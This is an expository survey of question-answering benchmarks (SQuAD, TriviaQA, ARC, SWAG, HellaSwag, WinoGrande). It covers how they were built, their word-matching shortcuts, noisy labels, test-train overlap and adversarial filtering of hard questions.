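A single yes-or-no mark on each word raised F1 by 13.6 points. On the test set, FastQA scored 77.1%, almost the same as BiDAF. DrQA, which had two ways of detecting words that matched or resembled those in the question, showed a similar effect. Removing either one lowered F1 by 1.5 points, but removing both lowered it from 78.8% to 59.4%.

These drops do not prove that the networks only matched words. Without the extra numbers, a network processes the passage before it receives the question, so it has to store everything that someone might ask about, and a person would also do worse under those conditions.

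FastQA's wrong answers are better evidence than its correct ones that it followed the rule of thumb. Weissenborn and colleagues found that the rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers, but a good reader would also have got those right. They attributed 35 of 55 wrong answers (64%) directly to the rule. Asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, for example, FastQA gave the date of the record high, which was in the same sentence. A system that worked differently would be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the rule. The samples are small, and the researchers judged the cases themselves, but 64% is too many to be a coincidence.

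Still, the rule was not enough on its own. The system without a recurrent network scored about 20 points lower than FastQA, partly because it was poor at recognising where a sensible phrase begins and ends. Weissenborn and colleagues took this as evidence that a good system has to use more than an unordered collection of words.

### One sentence is usually enough

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, asked how much of the passage a reader needs. They went through 50 development questions by hand:

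| Sentences needed | Share of the 50 questions |
|---|---|
| One | 90% |
| Two | 6% |
| Three or more | 2% |
| Not answerable from the passage | 2% |

One sentence from the passage was enough to answer 92% of the answerable questions. A standard word-matching formula picked the sentence containing the answer 81.2% of the time, and a trained selector picked it 91.2% of the time.

Min and colleagues then trained and tested a strong network, DCN+, on only the sentence that contained the answer. Its F1 rose from 83.1% to 85.1%. Some gain is expected, because giving the network the right sentence rules out every wrong answer elsewhere in the passage. But the gain was only two points, which suggests that DCN+ was already choosing answers from the right sentence most of the time.

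A fairer test is to have a program choose which sentences the model reads. When the program selected fewer than two sentences on average, a simpler network called S-Reader scored 79.8%, compared with 79.9% on full passages. DCN+ lost more, falling to 80.6%, so it had made some use of the sentences left out.

The researchers also read 50 of the cases in which DCN+ had the right sentence but failed on EM. In 58% of them, the answer was correct but did not match the key exactly. Logistic regression had struggled to find the span within the sentence, but two years later much of the remaining difficulty was disagreement about which words to include.

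Shared words still mattered after pretrained language models arrived. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021) reports that BERT scored lower on SQuAD questions that had fewer words in common with the passage. Easy questions can also affect what a model learns. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), Lai, Zhang and colleagues built two artificial datasets in which they knew which questions had a shortcut. Models learned the shortcut questions first, and they made less progress on the harder questions when the training set contained many with shortcuts. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that larger models and models trained for longer relied less on shared words.

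### The case for building it this way

The main argument for SQuAD is that its 87,599 training questions were enough for neural networks to learn from, whereas MCTest had been too small. Training BiDAF on them took about 20 hours on a single graphics processor. The CNN and *Daily Mail* sets were larger, but their answers were always names, while SQuAD's included ordinary noun phrases, verb phrases and whole clauses. In 2026, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the SQuAD paper a Test-of-Time Award.

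Networks trained on SQuAD could also answer some questions from other datasets. With a reader trained only on SQuAD, DrQA searched Wikipedia and answered 19.7% of a set of older questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, many of which came from real users. Training the reader on several datasets together raised this to 25.4%. On another set, based on Google search suggestions, the same change raised DrQA's score from 11.8% to 20.7%.

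In *Latent Retrieval*, Kenton Lee and colleagues describe the overlap between SQuAD's questions and passages as artificially large, but they argue that methods like SQuAD's are necessary to collect questions on this scale, and that nobody knows how to gather an unbiased set at a practical cost. They object more strongly to using SQuAD to train systems that learn to search, because with so many questions about only 536 articles, a system can learn which articles tend to contain answers.

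NewsQA has 119,633 questions written by people who could not see the articles, which suggests that hiding the text from question writers was possible at this scale. But it took three groups of workers, one to ask questions, one to answer them and one to settle disagreements. 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the article, and workers could not agree on an answer for another 4.5%.

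## What changed when TriviaQA's questions were written before the evidence was collected?

NewsQA's question writers had seen a summary of the article, so they still knew roughly what it said. Joshi and colleagues went further with TriviaQA by taking questions that trivia enthusiasts had already written for quizzes and only then looking for texts that answered them. Nobody had shown the quiz writers a passage and asked for questions about it, though some may well have consulted Wikipedia.

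### From quiz websites to documents

Joshi and colleagues built the dataset in five steps:

1. Collect questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, leaving out questions of fewer than four words, which were mostly too simple or too vague.
2. Submit each question to the search engine Bing. The query did not include the answer, which would have biased the results.
3. From the top 50 results, remove all pages from the 14 websites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address. Download the ten highest-ranked pages and discard PDFs and badly formed files.
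4. Use a program called TAGME to recognise people, places and other Wikipedia subjects in the question, and add their articles.
5. Discard every document that does not contain the answer.

Without the third step, many of the documents would have been quiz pages with the same question and its answer printed underneath.

Filtering left 95,956 questions, with 40,478 different answers, and 662,659 documents. It removed about 13% of the 110,495 questions in the unfiltered collection, which the researchers also released. The documents average 2,895 words, about 24 times the length of a SQuAD passage.

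TriviaQA has a web part and a Wikipedia part. In the web part, each pairing of a question with one page is a separate item, because the same fact is likely to appear on several pages. In the Wikipedia part, all the articles for a question, 1.8 on average, form a single item, because a fact usually appears only once in Wikipedia.

Writing the questions before collecting the evidence made the wording of the two less alike. Joshi and colleagues classified a sample by hand and found that 69% of the questions had a different sentence structure from the Wikipedia text that answered them. But the separation was incomplete, because a search engine tends to return pages that share words with the query.

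Quiz writers also know the answer, and they tend to put clues in the question. One TriviaQA question asks what L. Frank Baum, "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz", called his home in Hollywood. The answer is Ozcot, so the book's title is a clue, and someone who wanted to know the answer would be unlikely to mention it. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Kenton Lee and colleagues measured how much such clues help a search. They compared BM25, a standard word-matching formula, with a neural network that learned to search, and used the same kind of reader with both. On three datasets whose askers did not know the answers, the network did better by about 7 to 19 points. On TriviaQA, BM25 did slightly better, at 47.1% EM against 45.0%.

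### What the answer string does not guarantee

Joshi and colleagues relied on distant supervision, which treats a document as evidence if it contains the answer string. Nobody checked that the 662,659 documents answered their questions. Some of DrQA's training data came from the same technique, which *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* traces to earlier work on extracting facts from text.

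One question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean during the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. Joshi and colleagues contrast two texts that contain this title:

- The first describes the campaign and adds that it inspired a 1957 novel called *The Guns of Navarone* and the 1961 film of the same name.
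- The second describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 British-American war film directed by J. Lee Thompson.

Only the first text supports the answer. The second does not mention the campaign, but it passes the filter because it contains the title. A system that picks the title from the second text gets full marks, though it probably found the title by matching "1961" and "film". Training on such a text reinforces ignoring most of the question.

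To find out how often this happens, the researchers asked one person to answer 986 Wikipedia questions and 1,345 web questions using only the documents, and to abstain if the necessary facts were missing. The evidence was sufficient for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions, and these percentages are also the paper's human scores. The annotator did not have to confirm every clue. A document naming Brigham Young as the founder of Salt Lake City was enough for a question that also described the man as becoming president of the Mormons in 1844 and organising their settlement of Utah.

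An error rate of 20–25% is not unusual for distant supervision. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017) reports that the assumption failed for 20% of a sample from its own dataset, whose questions require combining information from several documents.

The questions that the annotator answered correctly, with their documents, became a verified test subset of 1,975 items. A system's score on this subset shows how well it does when the documents contain the evidence. The published counts are not quite consistent, since the verified Wikipedia set has 881 questions, which is 89% of the 986, not 79.7%.

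Even a document that answers the question may contain the answer string in several places. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, use the example of a question about which British general was killed at Khartoum in 1885. The text mentions Gordon four times: he returned to the Sudan, rebels killed him, the public acclaimed him, and historians have suggested that he defied orders. Distant supervision marks all four mentions as correct, though only the second describes his death.

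The lists of accepted answers add another kind of error. *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (2020) describes a question whose answer is Joan Rivers. The list of alternative names includes "Diary of a Mad Diva", a related title that does not answer the question but also appears in the text.

### Why BiDAF scored only 40%

BiDAF was one of the best systems on SQuAD, with an EM of 68% according to Joshi and colleagues. They adapted it to TriviaQA and compared it with a classifier that ranked the Wikipedia titles occurring in the documents. The table gives EM on the test sets. The ceilings show how often the right answer was in the part of the text or the list of candidates that the system considered.

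| System and part | All questions | Ceiling | Verified subset | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, Wikipedia | 22.5% | 71.7% | 27.2% | 77.7% |
| BiDAF, Wikipedia | 40.3% | 82.8% | 44.9% | 86.8% |
| Classifier, web | 24.0% | 66.4% | 30.2% | 76.7% |
| BiDAF, web | 40.7% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 90.0% |

BiDAF was designed for single paragraphs and could not handle whole documents, so the researchers cut each document off after 800 words. This left about 17% of the questions without an answer in the text. To save time, they trained BiDAF only on documents with the answer in the first 400 words, and for the web part they drew these from a sample of 80,000 of the 528,979 documents. Training also required the position of each answer, so they used the first place where the answer string occurred. In the Khartoum text, that would be the mention of Gordon's return to the Sudan.

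Missing evidence and truncation explain perhaps 12 points of the 28-point gap between SQuAD and TriviaQA's Wikipedia part. This rough estimate comes from the verified subset, where BiDAF scored 44.9% overall, or about 52% on the questions it could still have answered after truncation. The other 16 points could come from harder reading, noisy training data, or having 800 words to search instead of 122.

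Joshi and colleagues also went through 100 of BiDAF's errors on the Wikipedia part. Besides the 18 involving the answer key or partly correct answers, they found these problems, some of which occurred together:

| Problem | Errors out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The documents did not contain enough evidence | 19 |
| The answer came after the 800-word cut | 15 |
| BiDAF took its answer from the wrong document | 7 |
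| The text paraphrased the question | 29 |
| The answer required several sentences | 18 |
| The text contained similar names | 11 |

The first two rows don't measure how well BiDAF reads, since no reader could have found the answer in the text it received. The last three are closer to what TriviaQA was meant to test. One question asks for Truman Capote's last name before his stepfather adopted him. The article gives his name at birth as Truman Streckfus Persons, and only later mentions that his mother's second husband, Joseph Capote, adopted and renamed him. Another question asks in which television series Rebecca Front plays Detective Chief Superintendent Innocent, and the text describes all her roles.

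Within months, Clark and Gardner had raised the score by 25 points. They worked on the web part and reported the effect of each change on the development set:

| System | EM |
|---|---|
| BiDAF, as Joshi and colleagues trained it | 41.1% |
| BiDAF, trained on all the web documents | 50.2% |
| The same, with a better choice of paragraph | 53.4% |
| The same, with training that allows for several mentions of the answer | 57.2% |
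| The same, with an improved network | 61.1% |
| Final system, which compares answers from several paragraphs | 66.0% |

The first and largest gain came without any new method. Clark and Gardner thought it was probably due to using all the training data. They got the second by choosing the paragraph whose words best matched the question, instead of taking the beginning of the document. The matching gave less weight to words common throughout the document.

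The third change dealt with the problem of the four Gordons. If s(i) is the network's score for word i as the first word of the answer, and A is the set of places where an accepted answer begins, training minimises

−log (Σₖ exp s(k) / Σᵢ exp s(i))

where k runs over A and i over all the words in the text. There is a similar formula for the last word. Suppose the network gives the useful mention of Gordon a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.05 each. The total is 0.85, and training raises that total without requiring each mention to have a share. The network can therefore settle on the mention that best fits the question. In Joshi and colleagues' version, it would have had to aim for the first mention, however little that had to do with his death.

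The last change addressed overconfidence in networks trained only on paragraphs that contain an answer. When asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, one such network gave a higher score to an area of 1,160,000 square miles in one paragraph than to the correct 1,100 species in another. Clark and Gardner included paragraphs without an answer in training and made the probabilities add up to 1 across all the paragraphs sampled from a document. This made the scores of phrases from different paragraphs comparable.

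Only about 4 of the 25 points came from the improved network. The rest came from using more data, finding the right part of the document and handling unreliable labels. *QANet* (2018), which introduced another SQuAD system, likewise attributes TriviaQA's difficulty to its long documents, its noise and the possibility that a document is unrelated to the answer.

On TriviaQA's test set, Clark and Gardner's final system scored 66.4% exact match (EM) overall and 80.0% on the verified subset. With ordinary training, their network scored 72.1% EM on SQuAD. Exact match favours TriviaQA, which accepts many alternative names for an answer, and a person had already managed to answer the questions from the verified documents. F1 scores are closer, at 83.7% on the verified subset and 81.1% on SQuAD. When the evidence was sufficient, TriviaQA's questions were apparently no harder for this network than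 SQuAD's, despite the differences in wording. Much of TriviaQA's early reputation for difficulty therefore came from the documents.

### Taking the documents away

Quiz questions have to make sense on their own, unlike many of SQuAD's, so researchers could also use them without any text. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) ignored TriviaQA's documents and called the new task closed-book question answering, by analogy with an exam that students have to memorise the material for.

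Researchers took T5, a Google language model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and trained it further on questions and answers alone. They then tested it on the Wikipedia questions. The smallest version, with 220 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), scored 29.1% exact match (EM). The 3-billion version scored 43.4%, more than BiDAF scored with the documents, and the 11-billion version scored 50.1%. Further training to restore names and dates deleted from Wikipedia sentences raised the largest version's score to 60.5%.

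*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a further jump. With 175 billion parameters and no training on TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% when the prompt included 64 questions with their answers. Its score rose smoothly with model size, which the researchers took as a sign that larger models absorb more knowledge. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) uses TriviaQA in the same way, describing it as a measure of the factual knowledge in a model's weights. With 64 examples, DeepMind's models ranged from 1.0% at 44 million parameters to 57.2% at 280 billion.

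A closed-book score depends on which facts a model has learned. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the main subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly with around 10 such documents and more than 55% with around 10,000.

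Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the number of relevant training documents itself affects accuracy. They trained a smaller model twice, once on the full text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those with few, which suggests that the number of documents does affect accuracy. By contrast, on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, annotators with the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the facts that appeared in the fewest documents.

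Reading comprehension should not depend on already knowing the answer, which is why MCTest used invented stories. When a model must answer TriviaQA questions without a document (the closed-book test), it can fail because it never learned a fact, even if it would understand a document that stated it. When given a document, it can also answer correctly without using it. Roberts and colleagues noted that their tests mainly measured trivia-style knowledge, and they wanted to move on to questions that require reasoning.

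Some questions also work less well without a document. *ECUASₙ* (2026) gives examples of questions whose answers have changed, such as who was the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final in tennis, and of questions garbled by typing errors. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. Without a document to settle which year or person a question means, a model has to guess.

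Researchers still use the closed-book version to check whether changing a model has damaged its knowledge, although OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) called TriviaQA saturated. In November 2026, *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) used 500 of its questions without documents to test factual recall, and *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) used TriviaQA to measure whether altering a model made it more or less reliable about facts.

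### Questions that models had seen before

A closed-book system can also score well by remembering the training questions. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined the version of TriviaQA that researchers use without its original documents. They found that 71.7% of the test questions shared an accepted answer with at least one training question. The figure is high partly because TriviaQA accepts an average of 13.7 forms of each answer.

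Repeated questions are a more serious problem. Lewis and colleagues compared 1,000 test questions with training questions that had similar answers and found that 33.6% had a duplicate. For example, "What is measured by a Hygrometer?" was in the test set and "what does a hygrometer measure?" was in the training set. Quiz writers often ask about the same facts in slightly different words, and the questions in this version were divided at random, which can put reworded versions of a question in both sets.

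Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on three groups of questions:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | Answer not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, which searches Wikipedia | 67.6% | 87.5% | 66.9% | 42.8% |
| DPR, which searches Wikipedia | 57.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| BART, closed-book | 26.7% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 0.8% |
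| Answer to the most similar training question | 28.9% | 81.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

The last system only looks up the most similar training question and returns its answer, yet it scored higher than BART, a language model from Facebook. Repeated questions are so common that they account for more than three quarters of BART's correct answers. BART almost never produced a correct answer that it had not seen in training. Systems that could search Wikipedia did much better on unseen answers, but they still scored about 25 points lower on them than they did overall.

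Not all of that loss shows a reliance on memory. Many questions have countries or famous people as answers, so the answers that never occur in training tend to be obscure, and obscure facts are harder to find as well as to remember. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) divided new questions by what was new about them. On TriviaQA, the strongest system scored 1.5 points below its overall result on questions with an unfamiliar name and 9.6 points below it on questions that combined familiar elements in a new way.

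Lewis and colleagues had no comparable TriviaQA results for T5 because it was trained on a different split of the questions. On Natural Questions, the largest T5 model scored 77.2% on repeated questions and 9.4% on questions with unseen answers, the same pattern as the much smaller BART.

GPT-3 could not benefit from TriviaQA's training set in this way, because its prompt contained only 64 examples. But its training text included an enormous collection of web pages, and TriviaQA's questions came from the web. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raised the possibility that this text contained most of the test questions with their answers. OpenAI had checked for contamination by looking for ten-word sequences that appeared in both TriviaQA and the training text, and found them in 1,390 of the 7,993 development questions. GPT-3 scored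 70.8% on these and 71.3% on the rest, so verbatim copies do not seem to have raised its score. However, the check would have missed reworded questions like the one about the hygrometer, and Lewis and colleagues had found that those were common.

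## How did ARC decide which questions were hard?

Most TriviaQA questions can be answered with a fact that some document states outright. Clark and colleagues wanted questions that a program could not answer just by finding the right sentence, and looked for them in school science exams.

Researchers had been testing programs on exam questions for several years, and in 2016 AI2 had run a public competition with them on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Simple methods, such as searching for a sentence that matches the question, could answer a large share of the questions, so total scores mostly measured how well these methods worked. Researchers had an incentive to keep refining them, and the total could rise without any progress on the difficult questions. For ARC, Clark and colleagues ran two such programs on every question and put the questions that both got wrong in a separate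 set.

### Exam questions without a passage

The search for questions took several months because exam boards publish only a few practice tests. The 7,787 questions come from 21 sources, including state tests from Massachusetts, New York and Virginia, but one anonymous donor supplied about two thirds of them. The Kaggle competition had already used 43% of the questions. All are multiple choice, without diagrams, and were written for American pupils in grades 3 to 9, the youngest about eight years old.

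ARC supplies no passage, so a system has to know the science already or find it. A wrong answer may mean that the system lacked a fact, failed to find one, or failed to combine several, and the score does not show which.

The ARC Corpus is an optional collection of 14 million sentences that systems can search. To collect most of it, Clark and colleagues wrote about 100 web-search templates covering 80 school science topics and filled them in automatically. For astronomy, for example, two templates and a list of 360 terms produced 720 searches. A program downloaded the top results and split them into sentences. The researchers judged about 75% of a sample of 805 documents relevant to science.

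In another sample, they found that the corpus mentioned knowledge relevant to about 95% of the harder questions, though often indirectly. For example, one question asks what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the answer is competition for food. Hardly any sentence in the corpus connects the two, but some describe competition as a threat to a species and others say that threats trigger the response. A system would have to find one of each and combine them. The 95% figure comes from an informal check and is better read as an upper limit on what a good system could find in the corpus than as a sign that the answers are easy to find.

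### Two programs as filters

Both filters used an older and much larger collection of web text, with about 50 billion words. The first, the retrieval solver, works like this:

1. Join the question to one of the options and send the result to a search engine.
2. Take the highest-ranked sentence that shares at least one content word with the question and at least one with the option.
3. Record the search engine's score for that sentence.
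4. Do the same for the other options and choose the one with the highest score.

The second filter, the PMI solver, ignores sentences and looks at which words tend to occur near each other. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two phrases x and y occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that both phrases occur within the same stretch of ten words, and p(x) × p(y) is the probability expected if they were unrelated. Suppose "barometer" occurs in one stretch in 100,000 and "pressure" in one in 1,000. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in one stretch in 100 million. If they occur together in one stretch in a million, the ratio is 100 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is 4.6. Unrelated phrases have a PMI of 0. The solver takes single words and short word combinations from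 the question and from an option, calculates the PMI of each question phrase with each option phrase, and averages the results. It chooses the option with the highest average.

One exam question is about which property of air a barometer measures. The options are speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. The retrieval solver finds sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer", and the PMI solver finds that "pressure" occurs unusually often near both "barometer" and "air". Both solvers answer correctly, so the question is not in the hard set, which contains only questions that both got wrong.

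Another question asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it: lustre, mass, weight or hardness. The retrieval solver answers incorrectly because the text collection has no sentence like "a material's lustre can be determined by looking at it". The PMI solver also answers incorrectly, because "mineral" often occurs near "hardness" and "mass". A pupil who knows that lustre is the way a surface reflects light can infer the answer, but neither solver makes that inference.

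The Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that both programs missed, and the Easy Set contains the other 5,197. The names describe difficulty for the programs, which seems to have little to do with the pupils' grade level. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set, and third-grade questions make up 3.6% and 3.4%.

Whether a question is labelled hard also depends on the wrong options. If the exam had offered "colour of the box" instead of "hardness", the PMI solver would have had one fewer plausible wrong answer to pick on the mineral question. Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) removed the options from 2,985 ARC questions for *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*. They merged the Easy and Challenge sets, reasoning that removing the options can make a hard question easy or an easy question hard.

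### Baselines at the level of guessing

Clark and colleagues tested several more systems on the two sets:

| System | Challenge | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver, as used for filtering | 1.0% | 74.5% |
| PMI solver, as used for filtering | 2.0% | 77.8% |
| Retrieval solver, searching the ARC Corpus | 20.3% | 62.6% |
| TupleInference | 23.8% | 60.8% |
| DecompAttn | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
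| DGEM-OpenIE | 26.4% | 57.5% |
| BiDAF | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| TableILP | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| DGEM | 27.1% | 59.0% |

The two filters scored slightly above zero on the Challenge Set because they got partial credit for ties. None of the other systems did significantly better than guessing there, given the margin of ±2.5 points. On the Easy Set, all of those other systems except TableILP scored between 50% and 63%.

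Besides BiDAF, the list includes other networks that were strong for their time. DecompAttn had done well on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. DGEM was a newer network that made similar judgements about science sentences.

But these attempts were not independent, because every system except TableILP began by searching for sentences that resembled the question and an option, much as the retrieval solver does. DecompAttn and DGEM received the eight best sentences for each question and judged whether any of them implied one of the answers. BiDAF received the same sentences joined into a paragraph, and the researchers took as its answer the option that overlapped most with the span it picked. If the search found nothing useful, even a perfect reader could not have found the answer in those sentences.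 Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that such a search favours sentences resembling the whole question over sentences that each match a part of it and together give the answer, like those about threats and competition.

The Challenge scores therefore show that this kind of search fails on these questions, but they are much weaker evidence of how well BiDAF or DGEM could reason with the right facts.

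### Bad luck or real difficulty?

Clark and colleagues' results also make it possible to check what the filters selected. The test set has 1,172 Challenge questions and 2,376 Easy ones. Weighting each filter's two scores by these numbers gives its score on the whole test set:

retrieval solver: (1.02% × 1,172 + 74.48% × 2,376) / 3,548 = 50.2%

PMI solver: (2.03% × 1,172 + 77.82% × 2,376) / 3,548 = 52.8%

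So each program missed about half of the questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 23.5% of the questions (49.8% × 47.2%), or about 834. They actually both missed 33.0%, or 1,172. The programs tended to fail on the same questions, so something about those questions, or about the text that both programs used, made them difficult. But independent errors would still have produced a "hard" set about 70% as large as the real one.

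A miss by both programs is weak evidence that a question requires reasoning. The text collection may have lacked the sentence needed to answer it, or contained a misleading one. Questions can also enter the Easy Set by luck. When neither program has useful evidence, each still has a one-in-four chance of picking the right option. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.75², or 44%, so the Easy Set probably contains many questions that neither program could answer except by chance.

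The second run of the retrieval solver gives some idea of how much luck affected its scores. When it searched the ARC Corpus instead of the original text, its Challenge score rose from 1% to 20% and its Easy score fell from 74% to 63%. Its score on the whole test set hardly changed, falling from 50.2% to 48.6%. The new text was thus about as useful as the old, and the 1% Challenge score resulted from how the researchers had chosen the questions.

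When the solver searched a different collection of text, it answered fewer Challenge questions correctly than guessing would. Clark and colleagues think this is because some of the sentences that had supported wrong options were in both collections. If the Challenge Set had consisted mainly of ordinary questions that the solver happened to miss, the second run should have answered close to half of them correctly. Most Challenge questions therefore seem to be hard for sentence search in general.

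These results show less clearly whether the Challenge Set questions are also hard for other methods. TableILP, which reasons over tables of science facts, scored nine points lower on the Challenge Set than on the Easy Set, while the systems that relied on search scored 24 to 42 points lower. But TableILP was not far above guessing on either set, because its tables covered so little of the subject.

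### Filtering in many rounds

A few months after ARC, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a more elaborate method under the name adversarial filtering. The term now covers any procedure that keeps only the questions that chosen programs get wrong, including ARC's.

SWAG asks what happens next in a video. The system reads a caption and the beginning of the next one, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and chooses among four endings. The right ending comes from the real caption. To get wrong ones, the researchers had a language model write 1,023 endings for each question, then searched for those that were difficult to tell from the real one:

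1. Give each question a starting selection of the machine-written endings.
2. Divide the questions at random, using 80% to train a classifier to recognise the real endings and 20% to test it.
3. In the test part, replace wrong endings that the classifier easily recognised with others that fool it.
4. Divide the questions again, train again, and continue until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four small models that used only features of style, such as sentence length and choice of words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Paid workers then checked the results and removed endings that were gibberish or better than the real one. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, and the best models answered fewer than 60% correctly.

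Repeating the process would not have changed ARC's results, because its two solvers did not learn from the questions and would have given the same answers every time. SWAG's classifier was trained on the dataset's own questions, so after one pattern was removed, it could learn another. ARC's method was simpler, but its solvers could not detect patterns across the dataset, for example if exam writers tended to make correct options longer. ARC's wrong options were at least written by people who wrote exams, whereas SWAG's were generated by a program that introduced patterns of its own.

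Those habits became a problem within months, when BERT scored over 86% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings without the captions, because it had learned to recognise machine-written text. When the researchers repeated the filtering with the largest BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never dropped below about 75%, because none of the old model's endings were good enough to fool it. With endings written by GPT, its accuracy dropped below 30%.

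They used this combination to build HellaSwag, with 70,000 questions from video captions and how-to articles. People scored 95.6%, and BERT scored 47.3%. The length of the machine-written endings was important because two sentences gave people enough material to notice that an ending made no sense, while BERT often still could not tell.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, developed a cheaper method, AFLite, which removes whole questions, as ARC's filters do, but in many rounds. Each of their questions has a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it. They first trained RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, which they then discarded, and used it to turn the remaining 47,000 into vectors. After that, each round went as follows:

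1. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, and test each on the rest.
2. For each question, calculate the share of these tests in which the classifier answered correctly.
3. Remove the 500 questions with the highest shares, as long as each share is at least 75%.
4. Stop when fewer than 500 questions qualify.

This left 12,282 questions. One of the removed questions was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". Across the dataset, favourable words tended to go with the thing that someone liked, so a classifier could choose the balls without understanding the sentence.

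Sakaguchi and colleagues also tried filtering by PMI, but they measured the association between words and the position of the correct answer, whereas ARC measured it between the question and each option. They then grouped the questions by the position of the correct answer and measured how far apart the groups lay in RoBERTa's vectors. The distance was 2.53 before filtering, 2.42 after PMI filtering and 0.12 after AFLite. This comparison favours AFLite, which used the same vectors to choose what to remove, but PMI clearly missed most of the pattern. PMI counts individual words, so it can miss a pattern like the one in the monkey question, which depends on how two parts of a sentence go together.

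In a follow-up, *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested whether repeated filtering improved on a single pass. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI. Its score fell to 72.1% after a single model removed the most predictable examples in one pass, and to 62.6% after the full AFLite procedure reduced the data to the same size. The single pass therefore caused about two thirds of the full procedure's drop.

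### Hard for one model, or for all of them?

A filter that keeps only the questions a model gets wrong guarantees that this model will do badly on them. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that choosing examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. A new model can rank first because it makes fewer errors than the filter's model, or only because it makes different errors, on questions the filter removed. Filtering can also remove every question that tests a skill essential to the task, if the old model had already mastered that skill.

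Among ARC's baselines, the retrieval solver with the ARC Corpus did best of the new runs on the Easy Set and worst on the Challenge Set. TableILP came last on the Easy Set but second on the Challenge Set. It differed more from the solvers used to filter the questions, and a score close to guessing was enough for second place.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection with 18 language models. They filtered four datasets with each model in turn, then evaluated all 18 on the remaining examples. Filtering with stronger models generally lowered all the models' scores. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

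However, the order of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model typically dropped several places when the filter was based on it. Some of this instability is to be expected, because all the scores fell within a range of about ten points. On the two multiple-choice datasets, where the scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Small models' results on ARC's Challenge questions may also be unstable. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) measured how much the results of a 410-million-parameter model varied with the random settings used in training, and found that ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag questions were especially common among those with the least stable results.

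Five people had originally judged each sentence pair. Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filter, the less these people had agreed about the examples that remained. Some of these examples may have been difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Le Bras and colleagues had found something similar on SNLI, where human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. They accepted that AFLite might also remove examples that were easy for good reasons.

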